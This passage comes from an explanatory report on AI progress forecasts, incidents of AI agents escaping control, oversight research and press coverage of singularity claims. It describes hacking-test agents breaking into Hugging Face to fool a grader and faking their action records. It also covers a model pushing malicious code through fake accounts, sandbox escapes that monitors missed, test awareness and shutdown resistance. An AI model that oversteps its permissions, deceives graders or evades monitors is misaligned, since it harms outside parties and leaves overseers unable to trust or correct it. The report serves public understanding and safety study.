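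The change was abrupt. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly moved. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the AI researcher soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The group interprets METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 per cent.

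Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

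The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods start from what Anthropic has measured or reported about itself. If its figures are too high, most of the dates will be too early. Requiring the model to match the paper's estimate for May, a speed-up of only 1.2, also moves the date in the last row later.

The group publishes its forecasting record, which is mixed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75 per cent. The scenario was too fast for 2025, but the model they built afterwards was too slow for 2026. Other specialists did no better. METR's *Notes* include a simpler model by Kwa, from February 2026, in which AI does 99 per cent of AI research by about 2032. Mowshowitz reports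 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The acceleration compounds if *a* exceeds *b* and there are enough chips to keep the experiments going.

In November, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had put superintelligence most of a decade away, but on 13 November he said that AI would probably match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. Lorica reports that Pachocki similarly thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

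Success in mathematics is weak evidence about AI research, however. A model can work on a proof without running any experiments, and a computer can check the finished proof with little computing power. An idea for training a better model may take weeks to test on thousands of chips. The autumn's theorems therefore don't show that AI can get around the shortage of computing power that worries Whitfill and Wu.

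In a debate on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In earlier writing, Erdil has argued that AI progress depends heavily on computing and experiments, so having many AI researchers would not be enough to produce an explosion.

The 2027 and 2040 forecasts differ partly because they are for different events. A company could automate its AI research years before anyone automated nursing or plumbing, so Erdil's median doesn't directly contradict the AI Futures Project's. Erdil's 20 per cent, which is high for the sceptic in the debate, is easier to compare with the group's 35 to 65 per cent, although the deadline is a year later.

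The AI Futures Project's forecast will be tested first. By the end of 2027, at least one company should be able to say whether it would rather lose its human researchers or its AI ones. This will be harder for outsiders to find out unless the next assessment has fewer redactions.

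## Whether AI has become hard to control

AI that cannot improve itself can still be hard to control. Headlines about control tend to merge four different things:

- Escape: a model gets out of the environment its developers built to contain it.
- Misconduct: a model does something its developers didn't want, whether or not it has escaped.
- Loss of oversight: people can no longer see well enough what a model is doing, or why.
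- Loss of control: people cannot correct, stop or recover from what AI systems do, and the situation lasts.

Containment, obedience, monitoring and the ability to stop a system don't always go together. An agent might follow its instructions exactly and still leave a sandbox because an engineer forgot to close it off, while another might cheat on a test without leaving its sandbox. People might also be able to watch everything a system does but be unable to stop it.

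### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a piece of software with a specified weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it left off safeguards that its public models have. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from the internet and each other.

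*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. The three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 agents' records that included the chain of thought, the text in which an agent writes out its reasoning as it works. Any statement about what an agent "believed" or "hoped" is based on that text.

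About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most advanced public model.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note in an internal software store asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began to use the store as a message board, and by 26 May they had also found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't realise what the agents had been doing. On 4 July the agents' heavy use broke the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, incidentally wiping the message board, and restarted its tests.

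On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help in the rebuilt store. Three hours later, 53 agents were exchanging messages there. About 1,200 eventually joined in, one of which wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Many of the agents were stuck. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would also check *how* they had obtained each flag. So they looked for ways to fool the grader, and hoped that material on Hugging Face would show how it worked.

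In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' more important aim was to learn about the grader. The agents had assumed a different grader from the one OpenAI used, which checked only the flag. They could therefore have received full marks days earlier, and the attack did not raise their scores.

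On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face logins, and the next day agents got into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The researchers think an unexpected outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July, before anybody had connected it with OpenAI.

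Meanwhile, other agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert finally went off on 19 July, and OpenAI began to stop the test runs. It identified the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public a day later.

After its agents rebuilt the message board, OpenAI took eleven days to notice what they were doing. Hugging Face had taken about two days to remove them. The attack on Hugging Face ended before OpenAI knew about it, partly because of a process that nobody seems to have directed at the attackers.

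### Bad security or bad behaviour

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, call the incident a "gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI. In their view, the models did what people had built them to do, but in ways that people forgot to block.

OpenAI has since supplied much evidence for this. It had software that reads agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, since the company improved the software with hindsight. OpenAI also found that agents are over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

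But bad security doesn't explain why the agents attacked, and their behaviour was a separate failure. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness. One agent reasoned that it was attacking an outside company, "potentially outside intended scope", and added, "Yet goal solution." Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they realised this was out of scope and unethical. A few refused, including one that wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't."

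Riemer, Peter and Brian Jackson were all writing in July, before anyone had published the agents' reasoning. Jackson's verdict relied partly on the models having no goals of their own and on OpenAI being able to shut them down.

His case on goals is now a little weaker. The agents started with a task that people had given them, but some drifted far from it. They adopted aims from each other, and some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the group. One agent had decided not to harm an outside company's systems, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it took this as permission and went ahead. Nearly everything the agents did served the purpose of passing the test, so none of it amounts to an AI with an ambition of its own. But it does show that other agents may influence an agent's goals after a person has written its instructions.

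Jackson is right that shutdown worked. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and stopped when the company stopped them. OpenAI then took the research model out of use and encrypted it. But nobody at OpenAI tried to stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, because they didn't know about it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh emphasises those unnoticed days. In Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’*, he warns that a more capable model would have had plenty of time to find a way round a kill switch, though this is probably beyond current models. The agents' efforts to cover their tracks support his warning. They developed ways to make the record show one action while they carried out another, and about 7 per cent of the agents in the researchers' sample used them. All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive an automatic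 grader rather than people, but a false record would mislead a human investigator just as well.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". A plausible reason is that agents somewhat better at hiding might go unnoticed.

Helen Toner (2026), who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, goes further in a commentary for Fortune. She calls it an open secret among developers that they had long expected something like this and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent it.

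If the standard software had cut the number of attackers a hundredfold, in line with OpenAI's figure, seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. That would have been a far smaller incident, but it took only one agent to start the message board and one to find the logins. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once needs misconduct to be extremely rare, and Toner seems right that no training method can yet guarantee that. Monitoring and better sandboxes can limit the damage, but they don't stop agents from attempting an attack.

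Toner also points out that no rule at the time would have required either company to tell the public or the government about the attack. Much of the testing of AI models happens before release, but this attack came from models in use inside a laboratory. She suggests that companies run the same safety tests regularly, say every quarter, on their best in-house models.

The news from OpenAI prompted other developers to check their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases where Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. In each, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the open internet. These are clearer examples of what Riemer and Peter have in mind, because people had misinformed the model. They also show poor oversight, since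 Anthropic did not find one case from January 2026 until August, having missed it in its first search of about 141,000 records. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

### Attacking people outside the test

That July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a small simulated network. Internet access was on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

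As in OpenAI's test, the model faced a task it probably couldn't complete honestly. Constantin (2026) explains in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated. This could have been an honest mistake, since so much of the test was simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this by taking a summary of the model's work from just before the attack and adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With the edited summary, they both let the model continue, using simulated tools so that it could do no harm, and asked it directly whether the attack was acceptable.

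After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would hurt a real person and was out of bounds. After sixteen additions, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 could recognise the harm when asked, but this had little effect on what it did in the middle of a long task. Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models compared often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three of them. Even so, the gap is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict an agent's behaviour by asking it.

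Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model finds reasons for what it was going to do anyway. For instance, Mythos 5 inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Every justification that the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these had been ordinary errors, you would expect a few to favour caution.

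There is some evidence that this sort of misconduct doesn't simply grow with ability. When AISI analyzed cheating in its hacking tests, it found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not try more often. AISI thinks the details of how a company trains a model matter a good deal. If so, developers can reduce misconduct without making their models weaker.

### Better conduct, or better at spotting tests

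Anthropic's newer models seem to behave better. In November the company reported on tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where a model could reach logins or files outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used those logins or files in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Newer Claude models also began the attack on the software project far less often in replays of the AISI incident.

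That is a large improvement in a few months. But Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases.

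It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from models suspecting that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's own examination of what happens inside its models as they work. Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for doing little to estimate how this awareness affects the model's behaviour.

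A rough calculation suggests how much of the improvement over Mythos 5 could be due to suspicion of being tested. Suppose Mythos 5.2 always behaved well in the sandbox when it suspected a test, so that all its misconduct came from the other scenarios. If suspicion made the difference in 43 per cent of scenarios, the misconduct rate in the rest would be 3.1 divided by 0.57, or about 5.4 per cent, still far below Mythos 5's 39 per cent. Suspicion would have to account for good behaviour in about 92 per cent of scenarios to explain the whole improvement. The 96 per cent in AISI's test is higher, but a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought.

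Most of the improvement is therefore probably real, though nobody has shown it. After manual analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues thought that models' growing suspicion of being in a simulation may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than its predecessors. They had to leave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it suspected a simulation too often for the results to mean much. This problem will get worse as models improve, unless testers make their simulations more convincing.

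### Losing sight of what models do

Nobody can guarantee that an AI agent will behave, so companies rely on detecting misbehavior. Usually one AI monitors another's actions, chain of thought or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls a system "monitorable" to the extent that people can tell from this evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts and expected people's ability to oversee AI to erode unless somebody intervened. AISI then tracked what happened in its tests of new models and released the results on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

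The chain of thought has been unusually useful for spotting deception because a model that had to write out its working to solve a hard problem would also have had to write out a complicated plan to deceive. Models now have less need to write out their working. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a good competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

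AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, escaped undetected in 32 per cent of its attempts.

The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, about 16 per cent ended in an escape that nobody noticed. The refusals are reassuring about what the model would choose to do, but they don't make it easier to catch once it tries. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

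These results are more compatible with Anthropic's than they appear. Anthropic's sandbox test mainly measures how inclined a model is to misbehave, while AISI's measures how well it can do so undetected. Mythos 5.2 seems to misbehave much less than Mythos 5 did, but its misbehaviour would be harder to detect. Which matters more depends on how reliable its good behaviour is, and that is hard to measure when a model suspects it is being tested.

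Investigating failures afterwards, which is part of oversight, has also become harder. The agents left about 1.2 million entries on their message board, far more than three people could read in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They found that the copies made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. They saw no sign that the copies had lied to them, but say they couldn't rule it out.

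AISI still considers monitoring useful, and OpenAI's experience supports this view, since nobody had switched on the monitor that would have caught the attack. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and says other methods cannot yet fully replace reasoning that people can read.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of the US Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to include a way for people to slow, suspend or shut down an advanced model that posed a catastrophic risk.

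Ó hÉigeartaigh told Al Jazeera that a shutdown switch was a good idea but would be tricky to implement. He thinks it has to come with careful monitoring, and with alignment research so that a model "wants" to be shut down when people decide it should be.

The events of July show why monitoring is needed. OpenAI could have stopped its test runs at any time, but it knew of no reason to. Ordinary software has caused the same problem. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital lost over $400 million in about 45 minutes. Staff could turn it off, but they first had to work out what was going wrong. Since the July events, OpenAI has told its staff to pause any activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to happen automatically.

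The need for alignment depends on whether models resist shutdown. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that in tests, "the most advanced current models frequently make efforts" to escape it. Tests from 2025 support his claim for some models. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from September 2025, reports that several leading models resisted shutdown to finish their tasks, and that some disabled the shutdown program 89 per cent of the time. Training rewards models for completing tasks, which they can't do once switched off, so they could resist shutdown without having a will to live.

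Those tests predate all the models in the July incidents, so they support his word "frequently" better than his word "current". The events of 2026 offer only indirect, mixed evidence. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, one considered getting new access to another service it had been using but decided to wait. Another reported to the message board that its login no longer worked. Neither resisted much. But most of the agents had stopped the day before without warning, so they had no chance to resist, and losing access to a website is much less drastic than being switched off.

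The same agents had spent days getting round every other restriction that kept them from a passing score. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 occasionally ignored a written instruction not to attack. This behaviour gives reason to doubt that models like these will always respect a shutdown that stops them from finishing a task. Repeating the 2025 tests on the most recent models would be a fairly cheap way to find out, provided the models didn't realise they were being tested.

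Shutting down a model also requires stopping every copy of it. That is simple enough while all the copies run in one company's data centres. It gets harder if the model has spread to other people's machines, or if so many hospitals and banks depend on it that nobody dares to turn it off.

### Serious failures without a singularity

Escapes and misconduct have occurred repeatedly, involving models from more than one company. Oversight failed for eleven days at OpenAI and for seven months in Anthropic's oldest case before people regained it. There has been no lasting loss of control. OpenAI stopped its agents, Hugging Face expelled them, and both companies repaired their systems.

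The failures that did happen required very little of what people mean by a singularity. The models' weights did not change, no AI was designing its successor, and people had supplied the original task. The agents were also not superintelligent. Hundreds of them broke into a company to fool a check that did not exist, even though they already had the answers they needed. They were very good at one dangerous skill, extremely persistent, and poor at judging when to stop, a combination that can easily occur in today's AI because its abilities are uneven.

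A lasting loss of control might not require a singularity either. OpenAI could recover in July because it held the only copies of the research model and could lock them away. It expects many models outside the company to match that model's abilities soon, including open ones that anyone can download. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have it on their own computers. Smaller models may be enough for some kinds of harm. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that people could use AI tools to make a computer worm that changes its approach as it spreads between devices. The lead researcher, Nicolas Papernot, said the security risk doesn't come only from the biggest and most powerful models.

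## How singularity talk affects public understanding of control risks

Most people learned about the Hugging Face break-in from the news, and several outlets reported it together with Altman's claim that the singularity had arrived. Critics of AI hype think such coverage misleads people about the danger. Researchers have tested some of the critics' complaints and mostly found smaller effects than the critics suppose, but other complaints have not been tested.

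### The coverage in July 2026

The ABC News subheading reads, "Altman spoke days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own." That is roughly accurate, but it suggests that the hack prompted his claim, and none of the podcast quotations in the article mention the hack. The article also quotes OpenAI and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so all its quotations come from companies that sell AI.

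In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote, "It's easy to see why he might have a point," and cited the break-in as the reason. But according to the headline, an expert thought the break-in didn't prove him right, and the article later quoted that expert, Brian Jackson.

Al Jazeera opened its report with two films. In *Transcendence*, a dying scientist uploads his mind and becomes almost omnipotent, and in *Ex Machina*, a robot outwits her handlers and escapes. The report later mentioned *The Matrix*. It covered the Hugging Face incident only further down, among the reasons other people were worried.

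An early version of the same report survives because the Dominican Republic Post reposted it on the morning of 27 July. In that version, Al Jazeera ended its summary of Altman's claim by saying his comment had "sparked concern". The later version adds that some experts disagree, which is an improvement because someone who reads only the introduction now learns that the claim is disputed.

However, the new sentence combines three disputes: whether the singularity has arrived, whether AI is close to outpacing human intelligence, and whether it is about to take people's jobs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the researcher who rejects Altman's claim in the article, addresses only the first. Some of the doubt about jobs comes from a remark that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made to the BBC in 2023.

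| | How it explained "singularity" | Where the break-in appeared | Who disagreed with Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | AI can improve itself, and progress may be hard to control | Subheading | Nobody |
| Quiroz-Gutierrez | AI surpasses humans | Headline | Jackson, in the headline and the text |
| Al Jazeera, later version | AI surpasses human intelligence and can improve itself | Among reasons for concern | "Some experts" in the introduction; Ó hÉigeartaigh near the end |

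The three outlets each defined the singularity differently. Al Jazeera's article also included a fourth definition, from Ó hÉigeartaigh, without indicating that it differed from the outlet's own.

Other coverage was less precise. The website SAYS explained people's fears by referring to Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, and reported that the agent had broken into Hugging Face "without any human instruction". Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but people had told them to pass a hacking test, and readers need both facts. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says AI Has Reached the Singularity* cited two people to show that not everyone agreed with Altman. One was Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who dismisses talk of a singularity as speculation. The other was the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had called the incident "a wake-up call", but that remark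 doesn't show whether he agreed with Altman.

Headlines varied even more. Among those listed in Byoviral's *Sam Altman says we are in the singularity* (2026), the Jerusalem Post's cites an expert who thinks Altman may be right. The Times of India's calls his remark "another warning", although he had said the singularity would be "hugely positive".

### "Going rogue"

Riemer and Peter think "anthropomorphic seduction" affected how people understood the break-in. When people assume there is a mind behind an AI system's words, they see a program that gets out of a test environment as an escaping prisoner, and mistake a security failure for a sign that the machine is becoming conscious.

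The illusion would also shift the blame. Riemer and Peter object to the phrase "agent going rogue" because it "elevates and blames the technology, but excuses OpenAI's engineering". Such wording is hard to avoid, and their employer, the University of Sydney, published their article under a line about AI "appearing to go rogue".

TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI turns a semantic problem into a global crisis* (2026), a column published on 24 July, the day before Altman's podcast, makes a similar complaint. According to the column, "escaped containment" means that a software bug let traffic out, "went rogue" means that the model followed its instructions too literally, and "we are in the singularity", a phrase evidently already in use, means nothing.

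The first translation is helpful, but the second now looks wrong, because the agents' records show that many of the agents knew the attack was outside their instructions. A reader who accepted the columnist's version might conclude that fixing the bug had solved the problem. Playing down an incident can therefore mislead people about control as much as exaggerating it.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human-like terms changes what people believe about it. The researchers recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and kept 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions before and after reading a packet of articles. Most of the packets were neutral explanations of language models or of recommendation systems like Netflix's, and each of these came in two versions with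 the same content. The human-like version includes a remark that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers only to "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The 12 included people's fear of losing control of AI and how they divided responsibility for harm among the user, the company and the AI system.

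For language models alone, the evidence still favoured no effect on how much responsibility people assigned to the company. But it was inconclusive on fear of losing control and on blame for the AI, the two outcomes closest to Riemer and Peter's worry. The packets were much less dramatic than a headline about AI going rogue, and they didn't describe a break-in. So the experiment suggests that a few human-like verbs do little harm, at least at a single reading. Riemer and Peter's claim about how people understand an actual incident remains an assertion, though a plausible one.

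Another 97 people in the experiment read alarming articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing, but they were not clearly more afraid of losing control. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. It was about 37 for confidence in safety testing and about 147,000 for AI's impact on society. A factor of 37 would raise a reader's estimate that an effect exists from 50 per cent to about 97 per cent.

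A text's topic therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses verbs normally applied to people. If that holds for news reports, an editor who presents a hack as evidence of a singularity could mislead readers without using the word "rogue".

### Crying wolf

If people keep hearing that the singularity has arrived, and their lives go on as before, they may stop listening, even to valid warnings about losing control of AI.

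Suppose a danger is real in one case out of ten, and experts always raise the alarm when it is. If they also raise it in half of the harmless cases, hearing an alarm should raise your estimate of the chance of danger from 10 to about 18 per cent. If they raise it in every harmless case too, the alarm carries no information, and you would be right to ignore it. But the chance of danger would still be 10 per cent, so it would be a mistake to conclude that there is none.

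An essay published by the Social Science Research Council comes close to making that mistake when it sets fears of superintelligence beside a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. The list is a good reason to distrust people who name a date, but it isn't much evidence about the risk of extinction. Anyone alive to read it would find that every past prediction of extinction had failed, whether the risk had been tiny or large.

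In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who share his concern about safety damaged their own cause by insisting AGI was two or three years away. He says preparing for the future has to start with a realistic view of the present, and he thinks society should work much harder on safety even if it has 10 or 20 years. However, it is now less clear that those predictions were wrong. Several forecasters brought their dates forward sharply in November.

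Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) agree that warnings about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, but they argue that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect the end of the world to their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about nearer harms, such as losing a job or damage to relationships and mental health. On this account, people ignore the warnings because extinction seems remote, and would do so even if nobody had ever raised a false alarm.

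There is also little sign that the public has become complacent. An AP-NORC survey published in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. That doesn't fit well with widespread disbelief, although people can think this because they worry about jobs or electricity bills, not the singularity. A single survey also can't show whether Altman's claim changed anyone's mind. To measure the effect of false alarms, researchers would have to follow the same people through several of them, and none of the studies here does that.

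### Inevitability and the race with China

Altman's phrase "event horizon" suggests that the singularity is coming whatever anybody does, and if so, regulating it seems pointless. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch argues that treating superintelligence as destiny makes it seem more urgent than democratic governance or holding companies to account. The group is describing a possible effect, and doesn't measure whether people support regulation less after hearing such language.

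The idea of a race is another reason not to regulate. If people believe that a singularity is inevitable and that whoever gets there first will dominate the world, slowing down to be careful looks like surrender. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of merely talking about one. They warned that either might encourage developers to cut corners on safety or raise the risk of conflict.

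His later work challenges the premise. In a 2025 article in The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. Its government wanted to spread AI through the economy, and most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They wrote that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against oversight. A later paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

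Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of AI companies and investors invoking competition with China. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, on the grounds that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's AI policy suggestions to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times.

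Politicians also warn against slowing AI development. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance as worrying that if America pauses to work on safety, people could be "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

This is good evidence that companies and officials use the race to argue against regulation, but it is harder to show that the argument works. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but he said he objected because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the same week as Altman's remark, so dramatic events can also encourage regulation.

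The claim about China also needs qualification. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, though they spend far less than American companies. China's latest five-year plan also mentions exploring ways to develop general AI. A government that isn't racing can start if it believes its rival already is, which is why Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling. At least one anecdote supports this concern. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that America's AI plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

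### Whether fear brings in money

In *For 10 years, I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, published in the Irish Times in September 2026, O'Connell argued that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital". An article in the business magazine Raconteur similarly calls fearmongering part of the AI business model. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the industry has imposed.

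Warning that AI could end the world can also advertise it, because people may assume that such a powerful technology would be very profitable. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) extends this account of hype to governments. If AGI is like a nuclear weapon, its developers become strategic assets, and it seems reasonable to spend $500 billion on data centres, as the Stargate project plans to.

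But many of the people who warn about AI have nothing to sell. Ó hÉigeartaigh works at a university. Geoffrey Irving wants an immediate pause, which would badly hurt anyone trying to raise capital. The idea that machines could take control is also much older than the AI industry, since Turing wrote about it in 1951.

People with nothing to sell can still gain from worry about AI, because it attracts grants. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks, has paid for think tanks, fellowships and journalism on the subject. It is the main funder of Transformer, which published the history of the China race. Still, a grant for safety research is small compared with a share in an AI company, so money is a poor explanation of why most of these people are worried.

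The companies' leaders may also believe what they say. Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested in Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about the power of today's techniques are more likely to work for the companies developing them. If so, those companies would attract many sincere believers even if nobody there thought about investors.

People also claim, without measuring it, that fear of AI raises money. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* cites studies showing that companies win over investors by labelling themselves as AI companies, even when they have little to do with the technology. This shows that hype in general can attract investors, but a cheerful label is very different from a threat of extinction. The hype Altman was promoting in July was also cheerful.

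Fear can also hurt AI companies. The Current Affairs headline *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* takes the industry's warnings at face value and uses them as an argument against its products.

### Future disasters and present harms

Raconteur's writer also complains that far-fetched fears distract us from real problems, such as runaway costs and the concentration of power. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the same charge more passionately, arguing that suffering caused by today's automated systems becomes "background noise" beside talk of existential risk. Researchers have tested this complaint more thoroughly than the others.

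Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in 2024:

| | When | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | February | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
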